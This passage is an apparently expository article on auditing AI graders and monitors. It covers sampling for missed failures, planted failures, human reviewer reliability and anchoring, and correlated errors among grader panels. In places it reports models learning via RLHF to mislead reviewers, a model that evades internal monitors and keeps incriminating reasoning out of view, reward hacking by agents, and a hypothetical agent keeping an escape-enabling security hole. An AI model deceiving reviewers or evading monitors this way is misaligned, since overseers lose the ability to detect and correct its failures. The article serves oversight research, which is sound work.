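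For the company comparing models, the equivalent group is the flagged transcripts that staff discarded as false alarms, and an audit should sample these too. Grossman and Cormack propose reading 400 documents that the reviewers accepted, 400 that they rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. They shuffle the three samples so that the person labelling them cannot tell which group a document came from. If the 1,600 contain no relevant documents, elusion is at most 0.23%. The rule of three would give 0.19%, but Grossman and Cormack use a two-sided interval, whose upper limit is about 3.7/*n*.

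In lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices, US judges rejected proposals to rely on an elusion sample alone and ordered samples from all three groups. A June 2026 study of 45,004 documents by the law firm Redgrave, which Cameron reviews in *Gen AI TAR*, shows how much the estimates can differ. According to ACEDS, one search's recall was estimated at 100% from an elusion sample, but at 64% when an expert labelled a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the search had classified each document. Human reviewers had wrongly rejected the missing documents.

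### Reading suspicious transcripts more often

A company can find more misses per hour if it reads suspicious transcripts more often and corrects for having done so. It first gives every unflagged transcript a suspicion score, which could come from a simple classifier or from customer complaints. It then divides the transcripts into groups, or strata, by score, and reads a random sample from each group. If group *h* contains *N*_h transcripts and people find *x*_h misses in the *n*_h they read, the estimated total is the sum over all groups of

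*x*_h · *N*_h / *n*_h.

The ratio *N*_h/*n*_h is the weight, the number of transcripts that each reading stands for.

Suppose the score puts 50 of B's 60 misses among the 2,000 most suspicious transcripts, and staff can read 1,000 in total.

| Group | Transcripts | Misses | Number read | Misses found on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 2,000 | 50 | 400 | 10 | 5 |
| All others | 97,940 | 10 | 600 | 0.06 | 163 |

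On average the estimate is 10 × 5 + 0.06 × 163, or about 60, which is correct. A simple random sample of 1,000 would also give 60 on average, but its typical error (the standard deviation) would be 77 misses, compared with 43 here.

Without the weights, the company would treat ten misses in 1,000 readings as a 1% rate and estimate 1,000 misses. Weighting also made a large difference in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026). The researchers had a panel of AI models label 3,000 translated passages, deliberately including many that looked risky. The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but weighting the results to represent the full collection of 46,479 passages lowered the estimate to 2.9%. The rate was 28% in the riskiest group and below 5% in the others.

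A poor suspicion score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people make the final decision about each item and the classifier only determines how often they look, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains. In a simulation for the Reserve Bank of Australia, described in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), stratified sampling reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. The simulated classifier had a recall of 95%, so this was an easier case than B.

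The grader's own score can be a poor choice, because a grader will rate the failures it misses as unsuspicious. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways of ranking records of AI agents that wrongly reported success, the same kind of failure as in the chatbot example. The 10% of records that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated most suspicious contained 13% of the false successes, hardly more than the 10% expected in a random sample of the same size. A small classifier based on word frequencies put 72% of them in its top 10%. However, such a classifier has to learn from labelled examples, so it may do worse on a new kind of failure.

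Stratifying does little to rule out a large number of misses among the transcripts that look harmless. In the example, 94% of audits would find no misses in the second group and estimate about 50 in total. In most of the other audits, staff would find one miss there, and its weight of 163 would push the estimate above 200. Farahat had the same difficulty with the job postings, where one record that was read could represent 300 unflagged records, and the largest unflagged group accounted for most of the uncertainty.

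A larger budget helps mainly at the top of the range. Suppose staff read all 2,000 suspicious transcripts and 3,000 of the others. They find 50 misses in the first group, so B has at least 110 failures and recall is at most 55%. They will probably find none in the second group, but it could still contain up to 120 misses, so recall could be as low as 26%. A random sample of 5,000 with three misses gave a range of 26% to 83%, so stratifying lowered the top considerably but left the bottom unchanged.

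Importance sampling goes further and gives each transcript its own chance of being read. If a transcript had a 1 in 20 chance, a miss found there counts as 20. Reading only misses would be best, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that this would require already having the labels. If the scores used to set the chances are wrong, a miss can turn up in a transcript that had a 1 in 2,000 chance and count as 2,000. The paper therefore combines importance sampling with stratification, varying the chances only within strata.

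### Generating rare failures on purpose

Importance sampling can also reduce the number of responses a company has to generate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They computed the vector from the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe examples. The unsafe version produces harmful answers much more often, and the estimate corrects for this:

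estimated probability = average of *h*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Here *x* is an answer from the unsafe version, *h*(*x*) is 1 if a judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version, respectively, would produce it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. The estimate is then 0.2 × 0.001, or 2 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would probably include no failures.

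The correction works only if the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can, and it is imprecise if the two differ too much. So Angell and colleagues blended the unsafe version with the original, or let the original take over partway through an answer, and searched for the settings with the smallest error. On prompts that asked for harmful help and on tests for sycophancy and hallucination, their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

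They also found that small samples can put models in the wrong order. Five models each answered 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. It looked safer than a Qwen model at first, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request. Some of the increase could come from false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests.

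In all of these experiments, an AI judge decided which answers were harmful. The method therefore estimates the flagged rate very efficiently but doesn't account for failures the judge misses, a limitation that Angell and colleagues acknowledge. A company could have people label some of the unsafe version's answers, then weight those answers as the method does to estimate the grader's recall on failures the candidate itself would produce. Angell and colleagues did not try this. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

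### Planting known failures

The easiest way to estimate recall is to give the grader transcripts known to contain failures. If a company plants 100 failures and the grader flags 50, its recall on them is 50%, give or take about ten percentage points, and nobody has to search through 99,940 unflagged transcripts. The test of Anthropic's training monitor described earlier used known examples this way. However, planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones, in which case this method overestimates recall.

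*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted errors with a model's own errors in a system that answers questions by querying a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind, and an automatic score decided whether to withhold each answer. Fixed rules caught every planted error of the four kinds they were designed for, and the score withheld 70% to 90% of the kinds that depended on an AI judge. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself, which is not much more than the third to two fifths of unaltered correct answers that it also withheld.

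A grader can appear to catch planted failures when it would have flagged the same transcripts anyway. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that saw only an AI agent's final reply, using 200 planted faults that left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected any of them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, because it often flagged certain replies, such as those granting a full refund. To correct for this, a company can also grade a clean copy of each transcript and subtract the share of clean copies flagged from the share of faulty transcripts flagged. The correction matters less for a grader that rarely raises false alarms, unless the company plants its failures in conversations that tend to set them off.

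Real failures can also differ from planted ones in number and subtlety. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, the same judge scored 0.939 on false statements the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians curated. For omitted facts, the judge flagged a much larger share of real notes than of test notes, both rightly and wrongly. Each test note had one planted error, but real notes often have several, which can make a note easier to flag.

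A grader's recall on planted failures also differs between candidates. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) reports how often a 14-billion-parameter judge caught four kinds of planted failure in text from three models of different sizes.

| Planted failure | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the source | 20% | 82% | 89% |
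| Departs from the source ("parametric drift") | 17% | 48% | 77% |
| Wrong subject area | 27% | 86% | 88% |
| Poor instruction | 24% | 34% | 42% |

The judge caught between 20% and 89% of the contradictions, depending on which model wrote the text. Perhaps the smallest model's text often didn't clearly contain the failure it was supposed to. Either way, a company should plant failures in the winner's own transcripts, or at least in text written in the same style.

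Even then, the result depends on the mix of failures. Planting can show how often the grader catches each kind, but the company also needs to know how common each kind is among the winner's failures. In the earlier example of a safety measure, the grader had a recall of 76% when 80% of the failures were obvious. If a company planted failures in that mix, but only 43% of B's real failures were obvious, the grader's recall on B would be 50%. If B also fails in a way that nobody thought to plant, the test cannot show that the grader misses those failures. For this reason, Mohl and colleagues measured their scanners' performance on transcripts without planted flaws. They used planted flaws only to develop the scanners, because natural ones were scarce.

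Planting failures is especially difficult for intentional misalignment, where a model knowingly acts against its instructions or its developer's rules. Real examples are scarce, and the known ones are only those that somebody noticed. Developers can provoke the behaviour in artificial scenarios, or instruct a model to misbehave and then delete the instruction from the transcript. Models that act on such instructions often announce what they are doing, so their failures can be too easy for a grader to catch.

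Making these examples harder to detect can also make them ambiguous. Suppose a coding agent writes in its notes that a database function has a security hole it could use to escape, then puts the function into a program without fixing the hole. This is a clear failure. A developer might delete the note to test the grader on a subtler version. But the remaining transcript could equally come from an agent that made an honest mistake, so a grader that passes it has not clearly missed a failure.

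## How reliable human review is as the standard

An audit of unflagged transcripts finds a failure the grader missed only if the reviewer recognizes it. If reviewers overlook the same failures as the grader, the audit overestimates the grader's recall, no matter how many transcripts they read.

Suppose staff read every unflagged transcript from models B and C, so that sampling error plays no part. They confirm all the flagged failures but recognize only a share *h* of the misses. With *F* flagged failures and *M* misses,

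measured recall = *F* / (*F* + *h*·*M*).

| Share of misses that people recognize | Failures found, B | Measured recall, B | Failures found, C | Measured recall, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 50% | 80 | 90% |
| 50% | 90 | 67% | 76 | 95% |
| 20% | 72 | 83% | 74 | 98% |
| 10% | 66 | 91% | 73 | 99% |

Failures that staff overlook distort B's count more than C's, because the grader misses half of B's failures and only a tenth of C's. If staff recognize fewer than about 23% of the failures the grader missed, B appears to have fewer failures than C, and the company picks the wrong model after reading 200,000 transcripts. This can happen even if they recognize a somewhat larger share, when B's missed failures look more acceptable than C's. For example, if staff recognized half of C's missed failures but only a quarter of B's, the company would count 76 failures for C and 75 for B.

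People also make the opposite mistake of calling acceptable transcripts failures. If they did this for one in every 1,000 acceptable transcripts, they would add about 100 false misses to B's 60 real ones, and the grader's recall would appear to be 27%. Rereading the 160 apparent misses would correct most of these mistakes with little work, but it would not find any failures that the first reader marked acceptable.

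### Reviewers who caught fewer failures after a model's training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model's mistakes harder for people to see. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that a scoring program predicts people will approve. The researchers had people judge answers from the same model before and after this training.

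In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each answer. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions for each task, paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell reviewers which version of the model they were judging. The reference answers came from people who worked without a time limit.

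The table gives the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved, which is their miss rate. (Wen and colleagues call these false positives, because their "positive" is a correct answer.)

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, scores based on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scores based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
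| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates on questions that both versions got wrong, so the difference can't be explained by one version failing on harder questions. If each version had written 100 wrong programs, reviewers would have caught about 70 from the first and 52 from the second, so the second would have appeared to have 26% fewer failures. Across all questions, the approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

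The programming result suggests how people and an automated score can come to miss the same failures. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Reviewers put no less effort into the trained model's answers. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on true correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

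Both models had only 7 billion parameters and the time limits were tight, so the miss rates do not apply to staff who can spend an hour on a transcript from a current model. But developers often adjust an AI grader until it agrees with quick human labels. A candidate that scores best with such a grader may also look good to the people who check it.

### How consistently people judge agent transcripts

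Newer studies have moved to long records of AI agents at work. Most report how often two people agree, because nobody has a more trustworthy answer to compare them with. They often use Cohen's κ, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI judged whether agents had completed computer tasks across several applications. They read the instruction, every action and the screenshots, marked each point of a written rubric as pass or fail, and cited the steps that supported each mark. A second student independently labelled 30% of the runs from three agents, and a third resolved disagreements. The first two students agreed on 98% of runs from one agent, 99% from another and 89% from the third, with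 κ between 0.77 and 0.88. Even with the same rubric and similar reviewers, one agent's runs can therefore produce several times as many disagreements as another's.

General annotators did much worse on a vaguer task. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people recruited online rated conversations in which one AI agent tried to persuade, deceive or pressure another. On the 53 transcripts that two people rated, they gave the same yes-or-no answer 68% of the time (κ = 0.27). When they judged whether an automated scorer's findings were correct, they agreed 76% of the time, but κ was only 0.14 because they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Annotators agreed with each other less often than with the scorer.

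Some of the disagreement between the annotators and the scorer came from applying different definitions. One question asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The scorer counted an offer made at any point, as the question literally asked, but annotators consistently didn't count offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal. A company that treated the annotators' answers as correct would record these differences in definition as scorer errors. The check was still useful, because the researchers also found 12 cases in which the scorer had broken its own rubric.

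These two studies do not prove that experts are better than general annotators, because the experts also had an easier question and stricter instructions. Expertise matters most when a reader can't see the failure without it, as with a security hole in a program. High agreement among experts doesn't show that they catch every failure, because two experts can overlook the same one.

Reviewers also need evidence suited to what they are judging. For *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), five researchers read 300 agent replies as the requester would see them, without the agent's tool calls or their results. That was suitable for studying whether replies were understandable, but the company whose chatbot claims to have finished tasks would need reviewers to see the tool calls, because only those show whether the claim is true.

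A good test of reviewers includes successful runs among the failures. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one person with a software background reviewed 30 failed runs and ten successful ones without being told the outcomes. The reviewer did not flag the successful runs. Because the study used only one reviewer, it cannot show how much the labels depend on who made them.

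### Two readers and an adjudicator

A second reviewer catches some of the failures that the first missed by chance. If two reviewers each caught 52% of wrong programs, as the reviewers of Wen and colleagues' trained model did, and their misses were independent, together they would catch 77%.

Those reviewers got many of the same programs wrong. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the true answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers' verdicts would have a correlation of 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, with each other, but the actual correlation was 0.63. Some of the shared mistakes were rejections of correct programs rather than missed failures.

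The rule for combining verdicts also affects recall. If five people each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a subtle failure, at least one will notice it 83% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 16% of the time. A majority vote suits questions of taste, where the typical opinion matters. For rare failures, it is better to send every transcript that anyone flags to an adjudicator, who can remove the false alarms. In the study of the ordering agent, most disagreements between the two readers arose because one had overlooked a real defect.

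Adjudication cannot recover a failure that both readers pass. It can also make a test set too easy if researchers discard disputed cases. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed artificial transcripts of coding agents that cheated or behaved properly. They agreed well (κ = 0.82) and accepted about 81% of the transcripts, rejecting more in the subjective categories. Removing the rejected transcripts made the labels cleaner, but a grader's recall on the remaining ones may be higher than its recall on failures that people disagree about.

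Even careful readers make slips that a second reading would catch. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator judged 60 agent runs and pressed the wrong key on three of them. Correcting these three labels raised agreement with a rule-based overseer from κ = 0.791 to 0.900.

### Hiding the grader's verdict

People tend to move towards a suggested answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in an experiment with 410 online workers, who used a list of 20 labels to label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Some worked alone and others saw GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

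The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the form displayed the suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues used the unassisted labels as the truth and 0.79 when they used the assisted labels, although GPT-4's answers were the same. One rare theme, basing decisions on data, went from four excerpts to 19.

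Suggestions also made the workers agree with each other more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. High agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they all saw the same AI verdict. The workers felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster.

The themes were subjective and the workers were not specialists, so experts looking for a definite failure may be less easily influenced. Schroeder and colleagues also mainly measured how often people accepted a label the AI had suggested. An audit for misses depends on whether people overlook a failure when the AI suggests there is none, and their overlap figures do not measure this directly.

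*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small study with a different result. Two people checked an AI's emotion labels for 40 pieces of text, then labelled text without seeing the AI's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that earlier scores may even help people whose ratings are very noisy to apply a scale consistently. But consistency with the grader doesn't help when the purpose of the review is to find the grader's mistakes.

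Anchoring is hard to rule out after the labelling is done, as an August 2026 audit of AI recommenders shows. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) studied how often such systems recommend films, toys or businesses that are not in a catalogue. An AI judge compared each recommended title with eight catalogue entries. To check the judge, Ravikumar labelled 201 titles by hand on a form that displayed the judge's verdict. By these labels, the judge caught 64 of the 72 titles that were not in the catalogue, a recall of 89%. That figure is too high if the displayed verdicts influenced the labels.

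Ravikumar later relabelled 59 titles with the verdict hidden and gave the same answer for 56 of them. But the new form also replaced half of the catalogue entries, and all three changed answers involved replaced entries. A sample of this size would detect a ten-point effect only about a third of the time. As Ravikumar acknowledges, the check shows that the two sets of labels agree closely, but not that the displayed verdict had no influence.

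An earlier round of the same audit had a worse problem, because the form listed only entries found by the text-matching program that Ravikumar was testing. If the program missed a title's real entry, the form left it out too, so the program seemed never to miss anything. Ravikumar discarded those labels. A company would make the same mistake if it showed reviewers only the passages that its grader had selected as relevant.

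Reviewers should not know which candidate wrote a transcript either, since staff may expect the newest version to be the safest. Removing the model's name may not be enough. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, the identification code of each run contained the right answer, and the researchers noticed only after the first author had labelled the runs. (The first author reported not having seen the pattern, and later rounds used meaningless codes.)

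### Reviewers assisted by AI

An AI assistant can help a reviewer catch more failures by pointing to suspicious passages in a long transcript, writing tests or criticizing an answer. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely evaluated such help on subtle, misleading errors.

An AI assistant can distort a comparison because it may help reviewers more with one candidate than with another. Suppose B and a new model, E, each have 60 failures that the grader flags and 60 that it misses. The assistant can detect 40 of B's misses but none of E's. Working alone, people recognize 30% of the misses from either model, so they find 18 for each model and correctly see no difference. With the assistant, they recognize 90% of the misses it points out but only 10% of the others, because they trust it when it reports nothing. They now find 38 of B's misses and six of E's, so the company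 counts 98 failures for B and 66 for E, although both have 120.

The assistant improved the review of B but made the comparison worse. An assistant built on the grader would be the most likely to do this, because it would tend to miss the same failures the grader missed.

Audits of labels have the same problem. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a method for detecting when coding agents take forbidden shortcuts. In a blind audit of its test data, people working with AI assistance agreed with 97.0% of 305 labels. This audit would not reveal any blind spot that the AI assistant shared with the process that produced the labels. For *BenchTrace* (2026), two AI models labelled agents' failures from a rule-based draft, and human experts resolved conflicts over the kind of failure. A failure that both models overlooked would cause no conflict, so an expert might never see it.

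*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports agreement between a person and an AI reviewer separately from agreement between people. A second person, who had seen neither the earlier labels nor the AI's output, then labeled 150 failures, 50 steps without a failure and 80 records from the literature. A company with a limited budget could do something similar by having people record their own verdict first and revise it after seeing the AI's comments. Keeping both verdicts would show how many failures the AI helped them find and how many they marked at first but then withdrew.

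### What developers disclose about human checks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports on the capabilities and safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Mythos 5 scored about 4,100 automated audit sessions for each model on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Across the whole alignment assessment, experts also read hundreds of transcripts by hand, alongside extensive review by AI.

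Manual review did find real problems. During training, staff noticed that some tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords at login screens. A wider audit then found that about half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic also lists blind spots of the automated audit, including very long transcripts and non-English conversations. It reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them.

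The card's account of the audit does not give the judge's recall or its rate of agreement with people. It also omits how many of the hand-read transcripts came from each model and whether the readers had seen the judge's scores. Those details would determine whether the human review could reveal that the judge missed more failures from one model than from another.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports automated scores for safe answers and for resistance to jailbreaks. The sections that present these scores do not describe a human check of the grading. They warn readers not to compare the scores with those in older cards, because graders and policies change over time.

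According to the same card's overview, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to commit sabotage. If the grader relied on that reasoning, its recall could be lower for Astra. For example, if recall were 80% for Sol and 60% for Astra (invented figures), half as many flags would mean only a third fewer failures. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is unclear because the overview doesn't give recall for either model.

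OpenAI's June 2026 post on simulating deployment likewise compares forecasts with later counts. Graders produced both, but OpenAI doesn't report their recall against human review. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI describes investigating a low score for hateful content. It found that the grader had raised false alarms on requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. If developers investigate scores mainly when they look bad, they will correct false alarms more often than misses, because missed failures make scores look better.

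## What additional graders can and cannot catch

AI graders can read every transcript, so a company that cannot pay for enough human review may add more of them. It can count a transcript as a failure if any grader flags it, or only if most do. It can also use one grader to choose the winner and check that choice with a held-out grader, which played no part in choosing or improving the candidates.

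### Counting a transcript if any grader flags it

Suppose three graders each have a recall of 70% and their misses are independent. All three miss a given failure with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so at least one flags it 97.3% of the time. For graders with recalls *r*_1 to *r*_n, the general formula is

recall = 1 − (1 − *r*_1)·(1 − *r*_2)·…·(1 − *r*_n).

Independent graders also make recall more equal between candidates, which matters more for the choice. In the four-model example, a single grader catches 50% of B's 120 failures (60) and 90% of C's 80 (72), so the company wrongly picks B. Three such graders with independent misses would catch about 105 of B's failures and all 80 of C's, so the company would pick C.

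If the three graders share a blind spot that covers a quarter of all failures, their combined recall cannot exceed 75%, and adding more graders with the same blind spot would not change that. If each grader has an overall recall of 70%, it already catches 93% of the failures outside the blind spot, so the second and third graders together raise combined recall by only five percentage points. If the blind spot instead covers half of B's failures and a tenth of C's, the graders can flag at most 60 of B's failures and 72 of C's, and the company can still pick B even though B has more failures.

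Adding graders also adds false alarms. If three graders each independently flag 1% of acceptable transcripts, about 3% of those transcripts (1 − 0.99³) get at least one flag. Among 100,000 transcripts with 100 failures, that is about 2,970 false alarms for at most 97 failures caught. People would need about 50 hours per candidate to read all the flagged transcripts. If nobody read them, the company would mostly be choosing the candidate that sets off the fewest false alarms. Three graders with the 0.02% false-alarm rate of the first example would raise only about 60 false alarms in total, so the any-flag rule is practical if each grader rarely raises them.

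### Majority votes

A majority vote removes most false alarms. If three independent graders each have the same 1% false-alarm rate, two or more of them flag the same acceptable transcript only about 30 times in 100,000. But a majority vote catches fewer failures than a rule that counts a flag from any one grader. If each grader catches 70% of failures, the majority vote catches 78%.

A majority vote can catch fewer subtle failures than the best grader on the panel would catch alone. Suppose one grader is good at reading tool logs and catches 70% of the cases in which the chatbot falsely says it has finished a task, while the other two catch 10% each. If the graders' misses are independent, a majority vote catches 14% of these failures, and a rule that counts a failure when any grader flags it catches 76%. A company that replaced the good grader with a majority vote of all three would make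 a candidate that fails in this way look much safer.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared voting rules using 14 models as graders. The graders checked AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. People had labelled the feedback from six models, and about 7.5% of it was wrong. Most individual graders caught less than a quarter of the wrong feedback. A majority vote of the 14 caught 19.2%, and a rule that let any four graders reject an item caught 30.9%.

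The four-vote rule also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, which would be far too many false alarms if failures were as rare as 1 in 1,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of the wrong feedback but rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold, so a company would need its own human labels to choose a threshold.

Majority votes can also discard correct answers to exam questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but without an answer key, nobody can tell which model to believe. A company counting rare failures can avoid this problem by having people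 read every flagged transcript.

Some developers discard items on which graders disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of training with several graders, warns that this can remove cases in which a single grader correctly flags a safety problem. For legal answers, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) instead accepts any single grader's verdict of "incorrect" and otherwise follows the majority. This method performed best of the four the paper tried for combining graders.

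The right number of votes to require depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. Setting the threshold according to the harm from each kind of error, and accounting for mistakes the models share, reduced the average loss by about 16% compared with a majority vote. More than four fifths of that reduction came from considering the harm.

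### How often graders make the same mistakes

The any-flag calculation assumed that graders miss failures independently, but several studies show that their errors are far from independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this in its human-labelled audit by checking how accurately each of its four graders judged the responses that all the other graders had misjudged. If errors were independent, each grader would do as well on these responses as on any others, but the accuracy of three of the graders fell from 54% to 17%, from 59% to 30%, and from 51% to 23%.

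The same study compared agreement with accuracy for each type of harmful request. On several types, the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Errors in the human labels could explain some of this, because graders that judge a mislabelled response correctly are counted as wrong. Two sets of labels agreed on about 95% of the responses the researchers checked, so labelling errors probably explain only part of the result. The graders' errors also include false alarms, so the figures don't show how many failures all the graders missed.

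*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they make many of the same mistakes on exam questions. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even if different companies had built them. Using one model's answers to grade the others inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own counted as correct.

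Candidates that share a grader's mistakes also seem to get better grades from it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answers beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine graders marked free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the pattern held after accounting for the candidates' accuracy. For example, one Qwen grader marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

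### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Statisticians summarize this overlap as an effective number of votes. If *n* graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average verdict is about as uncertain as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

independent graders. As *n* grows, this number approaches a limit of 1/ρ.

Three papers apply the formula to current panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models pick the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check automatically generated labels for online shopping.

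| Panel | Graders | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

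Unanimous verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent graders of the same accuracy. The three frontier models in the fourth row were each right more than 90% of the time, but all made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The 21 graders in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them did alone, although Kohli's nine graders did no better than their best member. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that, on tests of sentiment and toxicity, adding a second grader reduced bias the most and graders beyond the third added little.

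Choosing graders from different companies does not reliably make their errors much less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors were clearly more correlated within model families than across them (0.53 against 0.34), but the difference was small in Kohli's study, and Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models. Combining strong and weak models reduced the correlation more, to 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model. But the small models were much less accurate, and on the main test the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three frontier models. Li and Hai found that repeated runs of the same model nearly always make the same errors, so running a grader several times adds almost nothing.

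These figures combine misses with false alarms. Li and Hai also measured correlation separately on bad items, where an error is a miss. They assume that each grader's verdict depends on a hidden score, and the scores of open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. In their model, if three graders each have 70% recall and this correlation, at least one of them would catch about 88% of failures. All three would miss the other 12%, compared with 30% for a single grader and 2.7% for three independent graders.

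Correlations between pairs of graders do not determine how many failures the whole panel misses. Suppose three graders each catch half of all failures, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independence would predict. All three could miss anywhere from zero to 25% of failures, so the any-flag rule's recall could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A company should therefore measure directly how often all its graders miss the same labelled failure.

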